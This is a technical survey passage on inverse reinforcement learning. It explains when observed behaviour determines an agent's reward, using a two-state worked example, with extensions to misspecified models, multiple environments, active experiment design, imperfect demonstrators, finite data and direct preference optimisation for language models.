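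Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are the same if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean 0 and unit scale. The probability that the agent chooses action a is then exp(Q(s,a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q(s,b)) over all actions b. The expected value of the chosen action, including its shock, is the logarithm of that sum. These are the formulas for a soft-optimal agent with β = 1, so nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether an agent likes randomness or acts perfectly on changing tastes.

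Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that any two rewards producing the same choice probabilities in this model differ by shaping. They also showed how to pick one reward by assuming that the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor, is known. In the bus problem, Kang uses engine replacement as the anchor. The anchor's probability and reward give one equation for each state, and these equations together determine all the values.

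Suppose the observer in the two-state example knows that moving always earns 0. The formula then requires

0 = −0.53 + v(1) − v(2)/2

0 = −1.58 + v(2) − v(1)/2,

and the solution is v = (1.76, 2.46), which gives the true reward (0, 0, 1, 0). An observer who wrongly assumes that staying always earns 0 gets (0, 1, 0, −2) instead. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because some reward satisfies it whatever the agent does. In the same environment the two answers rank all policies alike, so the wrong anchor is harmless. If the task ended after one action, though, an agent in state 1 would have no preference under the first reward and would prefer to move under the second.

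Newer algorithms have the same limit. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from a learner's, and trains the learner to produce transitions that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator's. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment, if training reaches its ideal end point, the classifier's score for an action is exactly log π(a|s), which one could estimate directly from the demonstrations. Separating the reward from the values requires further assumptions.

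### Penalties and limits that hide the reward

Not every bonus for randomness makes the reward recoverable up to shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a single state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. Shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards here, so the observer needs to recover only their difference of 2.

With an entropy bonus and β = 1, the agent takes the two actions with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. The logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is 2, so the observer recovers the difference exactly.

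Now replace the bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. This penalty also favours mixing, since it is 1/4 for equal probabilities and 1/2 for a certain choice. If the better action leads by d and the agent takes it with probability q, the agent maximises

dq − [q² + (1 − q)²]/2.

The slope of this expression is d + 1 − 2q. If the lead d is below 1, the best choice is q = (1 + d)/2, so an observer can work out d from the probability. If d is 1 or more, the slope stays positive until q reaches 1, so the agent always takes the better action and the observer learns only that d is at least 1.

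A limit on behaviour can hide the size of the difference in reward between two actions, even with an entropy bonus. Suppose the agent would take the better action with probability 0.88, but the limit is 3/4. It then takes that action exactly 3/4 of the time. A lead of log 3, or about 1.10, would produce the same behaviour without the limit, and so would any larger lead with the limit in place.

| Agent | Probability of the better action | What the observer can infer about its lead |
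|---|---|---|
| No bonus or penalty | 1 | At least 0 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.88 | Exactly 2 |
| Squared penalty | 1 | At least 1 |
| Entropy bonus, better action limited to 3/4 | 0.75 | At least 1.10 |

More generally, suppose the agent maximises r·μ − f(μ), where f is a convex penalty on the occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward makes μ optimal exactly when it is the sum of the gradient of f at μ and an element of the normal cone at μ. If f has a kink at μ, any subgradient can replace the gradient. For the entropy bonus, the gradient is β log π plus a constant that lies in U. If the agent uses every action in every state and has not reached any limit, the normal cone is just U, and the result reduces to the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

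The ambiguity in the reward therefore depends on whether the penalty keeps the agent away from the boundary of the polytope. A penalty always does this if its gradient grows without bound near the boundary, as the gradient of entropy does. The squared penalty and the sparse Tsallis entropy, which some algorithms use because it lets agents drop bad actions altogether, don't have this property. With these penalties, each action the agent drops brings back a term like those in the normal cone, an unknown reduction that can be arbitrarily large.

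### What the observer has to know

The formula for r contains β, γ and the transition probabilities, and behaviour in a single environment reveals only the last of these.

An observer who doesn't know β also can't determine the scale of the reward. An agent with the reward (0, 0, 2, 0) and β = 2 behaves exactly like one with (0, 0, 1, 0) and β = 1. The first agent might care twice as much, but its higher β makes it randomise more for a given reward. Van der Laan and colleagues set β to 1 by convention and measure rewards in the resulting units. This choice doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but rewards in these units don't show whether one agent cares more about something than another does.

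A wrong discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose the agent has γ = 0.5 and the observer believes it is 0.51. The observer thinks that adding v(s) − 0.51 Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) to the reward is harmless shaping, for any v. Real shaping would use 0.5, so this adds an extra −0.01 Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′), which can be arbitrarily large because v can be. With v = (−1000, 0), the extra term adds 10 to the reward of every action that leads to state 1. The observer would accept the resulting reward as an explanation of the behaviour in the table. At the true discount factor, however, this reward ranks policies the same way as (10, 0, 1, 10), and its only optimal policy is C, which does the opposite of A in both states.

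The demonstrations don't rule out this reward, although an algorithm that looks for small rewards would avoid it because some of its entries are in the hundreds or higher. A small error in the transition probabilities has the same effect, because it also changes which additions count as shaping.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

People are not soft-optimal. Among the evidence Skalse and Abate cite is that people discount the future hyperbolically instead of exponentially, that they are sensitive to risk, and that researchers can distinguish human data from data simulated with the standard models. They expect that no behavioural model will ever describe people perfectly, so it matters how inaccurate a small error in the model can make the inferred reward.

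*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* calls an assumed model ε-robust to some other way of behaving if every reward that fits the observed policy under the assumed model is within a STARC distance ε of the true reward. This is a worst-case standard because it counts every reward that an algorithm could return, including ones like the reward with entries in the hundreds, unless the observer has ruled them out in advance. The paper concludes that IRL is highly sensitive, because very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

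Some models are more robust to misspecification than others. Skalse and Abate found that the assumption of exact optimality is not robust to any. An observer who makes this assumption and sees the agent in the table use all four actions would have to conclude that it has no preference among them.

Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three models. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β), where Q(s,a) is the best achievable value after taking action a in state s, with no bonus for randomness. An observer who assumes this model always infers that the most frequent action in a state is the best one. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies whenever the agent takes its best actions most often, whatever the reason for its other choices.

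The entropy model falls between these two. A soft-optimal agent tends to go where it will have many good options, because it expects to collect bonuses there, and the observer's calculation corrects for this. If the real agent has no such tendency, the correction introduces an error. According to Skalse and Abate, an observer using the entropy model can still recover the correct ranking of all policies if β is wrong, but not if the model is misspecified in any other way.

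The error can be small. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It moves out of state 1 with probability 0.62 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.82. An observer who assumes an entropy bonus infers the arrow (1.27, −2.27) instead of (1, −2). Under the inferred reward, policy A is still optimal, and the order of the four deterministic policies is correct except that D ranks slightly above C when they should tie.

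Small errors in the observed frequencies matter most when an action is rare or when the agent barely prefers one action to another. If an agent takes an action once in 1,000 decisions and the observer estimates once in 10,000, the inferred advantage falls by β log 10, or 2.3β. When the preference is slight, a tiny error can reverse it. In the one-state problem with β = 1, a lead of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.5025 and a lead of −0.01 gives 0.4975. The agent loses little from this reversal in the same environment, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is as large as possible, because STARC distance ignores scale.

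Researchers have also tried to learn the behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning it together with the reward, from a single set of behaviour and with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. Shah and co-authors tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and had considerable practical difficulties. More encouragingly, Chan and co-authors found in experiments in 2021 that a more accurate behavioural model reduces the error in the reward.

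### Continuous states and actions

The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of soft-optimal behaviour if and only if they differ only by shaping and by changes to the reward in situations that occur with probability 0.

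For example, if an agent chooses a steering angle from a continuous range, it has probability 0 of choosing exactly 10 degrees, so the reward for that exact angle can take any value without affecting the agent's behaviour. The reward in a state that no policy can reach can also take any value. All soft-optimal policies in a given environment assign probability 0 to the same events, because each gives positive density to every action. The environment alone therefore determines where the reward can change without affecting behaviour.

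They also study how quickly an observer can learn a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. When error in the weights is measured by how strongly it affects behaviour, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Some changes to the weights only add shaping, which does not affect the fit, so no number of demonstrations can determine them.

### Language models

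Developers often train language models on human preferences in a way that fits this theory. The model receives a prompt x and writes a response y, which earns a reward r(x,y). It also pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the model's responses. This amounts to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(y|x), so the earlier formula becomes

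r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1.

If the whole response counts as one action, the task ends after a single decision, and shaping can only add a number that depends on the prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a number, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same policy. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two responses equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 then lead to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, as in the one-state example, and so do rewards of 5 and 7. Assuming that training reached the optimum, someone who knows the trained model and its reference can work out how much better one response to a prompt is than another, but not whether a good response to one prompt received a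 higher reward than a good response to a different prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues used this ambiguity to design a training method. In the standard model of human preferences, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore substitute β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for the reward and fit the language model directly to people's choices, without training a separate reward model. The method worked at least as well as existing methods in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

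A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) follows up direct preference optimisation at the level of tokens. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transitions are deterministic because each token is just appended to the text. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(new text) − Φ(old text) to the reward for each token, with Φ = 0 for a finished response. Over a whole response these terms sum to −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt x.

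Conversely, if two token-level rewards give every response to a prompt the same total, up to a constant for that prompt, then they differ only by shaping, because the running difference between them can serve as the potential. For example, one reward might subtract a point for each spelling mistake as soon as the model makes it, while another subtracts all the points at the end. Both lead to the same soft-optimal policy, so we can't tell from the policy which tokens earned or lost the reward.

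## Narrowing the set with more evidence

Each observation of an agent has a set of rewards that could explain it. A reward that explains several observations must be in all of their sets, so we combine evidence by intersecting the sets.

Suppose someone rewires the two-state example so that the action called stay takes the agent to the other state and move keeps it where it is. The rewards remain attached to the names of the actions. An agent with the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) followed policy A before the change. Now it always chooses stay, which earns 1 on every second step. The advantage test shows that this policy is optimal in the rewired environment exactly when

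b ≤ (2a + c)/3 and d ≤ (a + 2c)/3.

A reward that fits both observations must also satisfy A's original inequalities. The reward (2, 0, 5, 6) ranks all policies in the original environment just as (0, 0, 1, 0) does, but it fails the new test because 6 is greater than 4. The reward (0, 1/4, 1, 0) passes both tests, as does every constant reward. The second observation makes the set smaller, but the set is still four-dimensional.

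Comparisons between demonstrators work the same way. If one demonstrator is known to outperform another by at least m, Kim and colleagues add the inequality r·(μ₁ − μ₂) ≥ m, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the occupancy measures of the better and worse demonstrator. Any positive m excludes constant rewards, which observing optimal behaviour alone can never exclude.

Intersection is unforgiving, however. If one source wrongly excludes the true reward, no later source can bring it back.

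### Several environments

Soft-optimal agents reveal more about their reward than optimal agents do. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to the shaping subspace U. Its behaviour in a second environment with the same reward determines the reward up to that environment's own shaping subspace, U′. A change to the reward leaves the behaviour in both environments unchanged only if it lies in U ∩ U′. Both subspaces always contain the constants, so an observer can at best recover the reward up to an additive constant.

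The rewired example achieves this. With the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and β = 1, the logarithms of the soft-optimal action probabilities are as follows.

| Environment | (1,stay) | (1,move) | (2,stay) | (2,move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −1.58 |
| Rewired | −0.56 | −0.84 | −0.40 | −1.12 |

The observer doesn't know the values v₁ and v₂ of the two states in the original environment, or their values w₁ and w₂ in the rewired one. But both environments must give the same reward for each pair, which leads to four equations:

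−0.88 + v₁/2 = −0.56 + w₁ − w₂/2

−0.53 + v₁ − v₂/2 = −0.84 + w₁/2

−0.23 + v₂/2 = −0.40 + w₂ − w₁/2

−1.58 + v₂ − v₁/2 = −1.12 + w₂/2.

The second and fourth equations give w₁ = 2v₁ − v₂ + 0.62 and w₂ = 2v₂ − v₁ − 0.92. Substituting these into either the first or the third gives v₂ − v₁ = 0.70. With v = (0, 0.70), the reward is (−0.88, −0.88, 0.12, −0.88), which is the true reward minus 0.88. Any other v with the same difference changes only the constant.

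Cao and colleagues proved when this works in general. They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) = w(s) − γ′ Σ P′(s′|s,a)w(s′) for all s and a

holds only when v or w is constant. Soft-optimal behaviour in two such environments determines the reward up to a constant.

A computer can check an equivalent condition that Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Write the shaping rewards of each environment as the columns of a matrix, one column per state, and put the two matrices side by side. The combined matrix has 2|S| columns, and its rank is 2|S| minus the dimension of U ∩ U′. The observer can therefore recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is

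2|S| − 1.

In the example, the rank is 3. Rolland and colleagues also drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. On a grid with 100 squares, changing how often the agent's moves went astray was enough.

### Discount factors and deadlines

The second environment can have the same transitions as the first if its discount factor is different. Changing γ from 1/2 to 1/4 in the two-state example leaves only a constant. To see why, suppose a change of reward is undetectable under both discount factors γ and γ′. Writing P_a for the transition matrix of action a, we have v − γP_a v = w − γ′P_a w for every action, which rearranges to

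P_a(γv − γ′w) = v − w.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected next value of the function γv − γ′w is the same whichever action the agent takes. In the example, the two actions always lead to different states, so this function must be constant. Then v − w is constant too, and since γ and γ′ differ, v and w must each be constant.

This method needs two agents who share a reward but have different discount factors, both known to the observer. A single agent facing a deadline can provide the same kind of evidence, because its planning horizon shortens as the deadline approaches.

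Suppose the agent in the two-state example has two steps left, with γ = 1/2 and β = 1. On the last step nothing follows, so the log-odds of its choices are differences in reward. It picks each action in state 1 half the time, so a = b, and its log-odds for staying in state 2 are 1, so c = d + 1. With one step left, state 1 is worth a + log 2 = a + 0.69, and state 2 is worth d + log(1 + e) = d + 1.31. One step earlier, the agent's log-odds for moving out of state 1 are half the difference between these values. The observer sees log-odds of 0.31, so the difference is 0.62 and d = a. These equations determine all four rewards up to an added constant.

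Cao and colleagues show that this works in a deterministic environment if the agent can remain in its starting state and the deadline allows at least one more step than the agent needs to reach the furthest state. The reward must stay the same throughout, and the observer must see how the agent behaves with every possible number of steps left, which takes many separate episodes.

### Environments that are too similar

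The rank condition either holds or fails, but with finite data it also matters how close it is to failing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and two actions. In the first environment the actions have no effect, and in the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. The rank condition holds however slight that effect is, but the demonstrators' behaviour is also nearly optimal for the true reward multiplied by −1. An observer with finite data might infer that reward, and a policy optimised for it would do very badly in a third environment where actions matter.

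They propose measuring how different two environments are by the principal angles between their shaping subspaces. One angle is always 0, because both subspaces contain the constants. The table gives the other angle for three possible second environments in the two-state example. The last column gives the largest factor by which solving for the values can magnify errors in the differences between the observed log-probabilities.

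| Second environment | Angle | Largest magnification |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and move swapped | 53° | 1 |
| γ = 1/4 | 12.5° | 4.3 |
| γ = 0.51 | 0.5° | 112 |

All three satisfy the rank condition, but the last is almost useless in practice. The same sensitivity affects the rank test itself when the transition probabilities are estimates. Rolland and colleagues show that the true environments pass if the reciprocal of the magnification, calculated from the estimates, is greater than

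ε√(2k) × (the larger discount factor),

where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix. With two actions and γ = 1/2, this threshold is just ε.

### What no environment reveals

Some features of the world, such as the weather, change in ways the agent can't influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such an exogenous variable, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. This is because any reward g that depends only on the weather is a shaping reward. It comes from the potential v = (I − γT)⁻¹g, where T is the weather's transition matrix, and such a potential exists in every environment, even if each has a different climate. Adding a reward for sunshine to a farmer's reward function therefore wouldn't change how the farmer farms in any of them.

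This ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent still cannot control the weather. In a grid world with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward, but demonstrations under four different wind distributions let them predict optimal behaviour under others. Adding more demonstrators gave no further information. They also studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently. Recovering the reward with 400 states requires a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552.

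Using multiple environments to narrow the set also fails when the demonstrator hasn't adapted to the new one. A person who keeps pressing the old buttons after someone has rewired them is not acting optimally, but the equations are based on optimal behavior, so the inferred reward wrongly reflects the habit.

### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design environments can test what the agent's reward is much more directly. Amin and Singh consider an exactly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities.

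To find the best state, the experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other member of the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates. She then finds the worst state the same way. In the remaining experiments, the agent in every other state can either stay there or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, the experimenter raises α next time, and if it stays, she lowers α. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

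With d states, this finds every reward to within ε on that scale in a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, ten experiments find the best state, ten more find the worst and about seven determine the other rewards. The original scale and added constant remain unknown, since no exactly optimal behaviour depends on them. The method also can't recognise an agent with a constant reward, because such an agent may choose arbitrarily in every experiment.

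Real experimenters have fewer options. They may be able to move the walls of a maze, for example, but not teleport the agent across it. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment whose worst-case result removes the largest volume of the remaining rewards. If the best possible strategy removes a volume V* in n experiments, the greedy rule removes a volume within ε of V* in n ln(V*/ε) experiments. Computing the rule exactly is impractical, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

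They tested the idea on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first applied Ng and Russell's margin method to 100 random mazes, one at a time, with various penalties. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a similar choice for soft-optimal demonstrators in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the experimenter has a fixed list of environments. These assumptions suit a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction or mass is easy but each demonstration requires a skilled operator.

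Their algorithm first cycles through every environment on the list, because early estimates are too poor to guide the choice. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where the optimal policy is most sensitive to reward changes in the directions that the data have covered least. After n rounds, the loss from using the estimated reward in any listed environment is on the order of 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, however long the list is. In experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the experimenter knows how strongly the demonstrator prefers randomness. Villin and colleagues show that using a wrong value for this preference adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's resulting suboptimality.

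### Restricting the possible rewards

Assumptions about the reward also combine by intersection, and they require no new data. If the observer assumes that the reward belongs to some class, only the members of that class in r + U remain.

Suppose the reward in the two-state example depends only on the state. Both states then offer the same choice of next state, so the value of state 2 exceeds that of state 1 by R(2) − R(1). In either state, a soft-optimal agent with β = 1 chooses state 2 next with log-odds γ[R(2) − R(1)]. If the observer sees it do so with probability 0.62, the log-odds are 1/2 and the rewards differ by 1. This determines the reward up to an additive constant, or exactly if the observer knows that R(1) = 0.

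In general, one environment is enough for state-only rewards if constants are the only functions of the next state whose expected value never depends on the action. Equivalently, stacking the differences between the actions' transition matrices must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues point out that two discount factors determine an action-dependent reward under exactly the same condition.

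A robot that has to move one square up, down, left or right at each step on a chessboard violates this condition. It alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so its behaviour can't reveal how much it prefers one colour to the other. Allowing it to stay put would solve the problem. Cao and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, a chain of links must connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state.

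Behaviour sometimes shows that the state-only assumption is wrong. The soft-optimal agent with the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) heads for state 2 with log-odds of 0.35 from state 1 and 1.35 from state 2, but any state-only reward would make the two equal. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that come closest to satisfying the equations. Here that means log-odds of 0.85, which give the reward (0, −1/2, 3/2, 1) up to a constant. This reward explains the behaviour in this environment perfectly, but it differs from the true reward by a shaping term. An observer can test an assumption this way only if the assumption leaves fewer unknowns than the policy has independent probabilities.

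The same approach covers rewards that are weighted sums of d known, linearly independent features. The observer adds the features as extra columns beside the shaping rewards of one environment. If the matrix has rank |S| + d, no nonzero combination of features is a shaping reward, and the observer can recover the weights exactly. If some combination of the features is a nonzero constant, the rank is at most |S| + d − 1, and reaching that rank is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues give the version for two environments, with 2|S| in place of |S|. In their investment model, the reward combines three features: output, existing capital and new investment. The rank is 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, so the observer can recover the reward exactly, which the exogenous variable would otherwise prevent.

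Sometimes the observer knows only that the reward is simple. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that change over time, where each time step adds its own ambiguity. One assumption is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extends each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain it, and provably finds an explanation with the fewest changes. The other assumption is that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few unknown features, so the table of rewards over time has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values.

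The first method needs a lot of data. On a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward, it found all five changes when given the exact policy. With sampled demonstrations, it recovered the correct times in every run only with 8,000,000 trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1,000,000 trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. Shehab and colleagues allow for sampling error by accepting any policy close to the observed frequencies, so when data are scarce, a reward with fewer changes can fit.

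### Imperfect demonstrators

The methods above assume that demonstrators are optimal or soft-optimal. The linear test that Kim and colleagues use for a nearly optimal demonstrator extends to several imperfect ones. Each demonstrator k is declared to lose at most εₖ in return compared with the best policy, and a reward stays in the set only if all these bounds hold under it. The best achievable return depends on the reward but not on the demonstrator, so a single linear program with one set of numbers v(s) covers all the demonstrators. Rewards are again non-negative and add up to 1, since a bound on lost return is meaningful only when the reward scale is fixed.

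Suppose the true reward in the two-state example is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the only demonstrator follows B, with a correct bound of 1/4 on its loss. The remaining set includes (1, 0, 0, 0), under which policy A, which is optimal under the true reward, loses 3/4. Now suppose we add a demonstrator who always moves out of state 1 and stays in state 2 with probability 3/4. This policy also loses 1/4 under the true reward, but it loses 3/4 under (1, 0, 0, 0), where it earns nothing, so its bound excludes that reward. Adding this second suboptimal demonstrator halves the most that A can lose under any remaining reward, from 3/4 to 3/8. A loses 3/8 under (1/4, 0, 0, 3/4), for example.

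A new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when its bound is smaller than its largest loss under any reward still in the set. Here that loss is 3/4. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks if the bound is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs nobody has used before, divided by the number of pairs already used. The second demonstrator spends half its time on new pairs, and B uses two, so the threshold is 1/4. A bound of exactly 1/4 doesn't meet this condition, but the set still shrinks because 1/4 is less than 3/4.

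They prove two guarantees about how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any remaining reward. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal policy. If the mixture's occupancy measure is μ and its average bound is ε, the loss is at most

‖μ − μ*‖₁ + ε,

where μ* is the optimal occupancy measure and the first term adds up the absolute differences between the entries. The mixture loses at most ε under any remaining reward, and no reward exceeds 1, so moving from the mixture to μ* can't cost more than the distance between them.

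The second guarantee can hold even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. A reward is wrong here if μ* loses more than δ under it. Such a reward is ruled out if, for some demonstrator and some other reward r′ that makes μ* optimal, two conditions hold. The demonstrator must lose at least εₖ − δ under r′, so that the bound is nearly tight, and μ* must lead the demonstrator by at least as much under the wrong reward as under r′. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator then trails μ* by at least εₖ − δ, and μ* trails the best policy by more than δ, so the demonstrator's total loss exceeds the bound εₖ. If every wrong reward can be ruled out this way, μ* loses at most δ under all those that remain. Demonstrators with different skills can together achieve this, but not if their bounds are very cautious, because such bounds are never nearly tight.

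Kim and colleagues compared the method with maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a single reward that makes all the demonstrations most probable. They used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, and demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward.

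| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, but the method avoids constants by choosing the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a worse baseline policy. Maximum entropy performs poorly because it tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often. Kim and colleagues construct a simple case with one nearly perfect demonstrator and many who always take the wrong action and have a declared bound of 1. That bound rules out no reward functions, so the bad demonstrators don't affect the intersection, whereas maximum entropy favours the wrong action because most demonstrators take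 it.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a sequence of calls to tools such as add and divide, and each of five demonstrators knew only one tool. The model scored the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. The set-up was favourable, though, because the demonstrators' mistakes were more uniform than human mistakes usually are. Demonstrators wrote "unknown" for every tool they didn't know, and the baseline solution consisted entirely of "unknown", so their mistakes cancelled out of the comparison.

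These results depend on the declared bounds. A bound that is too low can exclude the true reward, while one that is too high only keeps extra rewards. In the two-state example, declaring a bound of 1/8 for the second demonstrator would exclude the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), because that demonstrator's actual loss is 1/4. The observer would see no sign of the error, because a constant reward satisfies every bound and so the set is never empty. Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator and didn't vary it. When the true losses are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data.

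### Finite data

With finite data, the observer intersects estimated sets, which may have no reward in common. In the rewired example, the first and third equations gave the same value of v₂ − v₁ because the probabilities were exact. With observed frequencies, the two values would almost never match exactly, so a practical method has to tolerate small violations, as Shehab and colleagues' method does.

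Researchers measure the error of an estimated set with the Hausdorff distance, which is the larger of two numbers. The first is the largest distance from any reward in the true set to the nearest reward in the estimated set. The second is the largest distance from any reward in the estimated set to the nearest reward in the true set. Both are needed. For the observer who computes the cone of A because the demonstrator's occasional stays in state 1 went unseen, the first number is 0. The second is positive, because the cone also contains (0, 0, 1, 0), and the nearest reward that fits the true behaviour, (1/4, −1/4, 3/4, 0), differs from it by 1/4 in three entries.

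Kim and colleagues connect this distance to lost return. If the truly optimal policy loses at most δ in return under every remaining reward, then each of those rewards is within a distance Cδ of a reward that makes that policy optimal, where the constant C depends only on the environment.

The sample-size result of Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli concerns this two-way distance. Halving the permitted error quadruples the data required. The number of states appears in the formula twice because the observer must learn the probabilities of all possible next states for each state-action pair.

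Komanduru and Honorio set the easier goal of finding one reward that makes the observed policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, the number of samples their method needs grows as n² log(nk), and it needs more if the policy is only slightly better than its alternatives. This guarantee does not cover the rest of the feasible set.

In both results, the observer can collect transitions for every action. A fixed set of recordings may never show some actions, and then more recordings of the same behaviour don't help. Any single estimate of the feasible set depends on a guess about where the unseen actions lead, and if the guess is wrong, the estimate's error never shrinks to 0. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore estimate two sets, a smaller inner one and a larger outer one. With enough data to rule out sampling error, every reward in the inner set explains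 the behaviour, and the outer set contains every reward that does.

The gap between the two sets comes from missing transitions, so even a poor demonstrator can help close it. For the agent that starts in state 1 and stays there, the reward (1, 0, 0, 3) was in the outer set but not the inner one, because the action that earns 3 might have been repeatable. Recordings of someone who leaves state 1 and comes straight back would show that this action returns the agent to state 1. If the observer knows that transitions are deterministic, one such trip is enough to place (1, 0, 0, 3) in the inner set.
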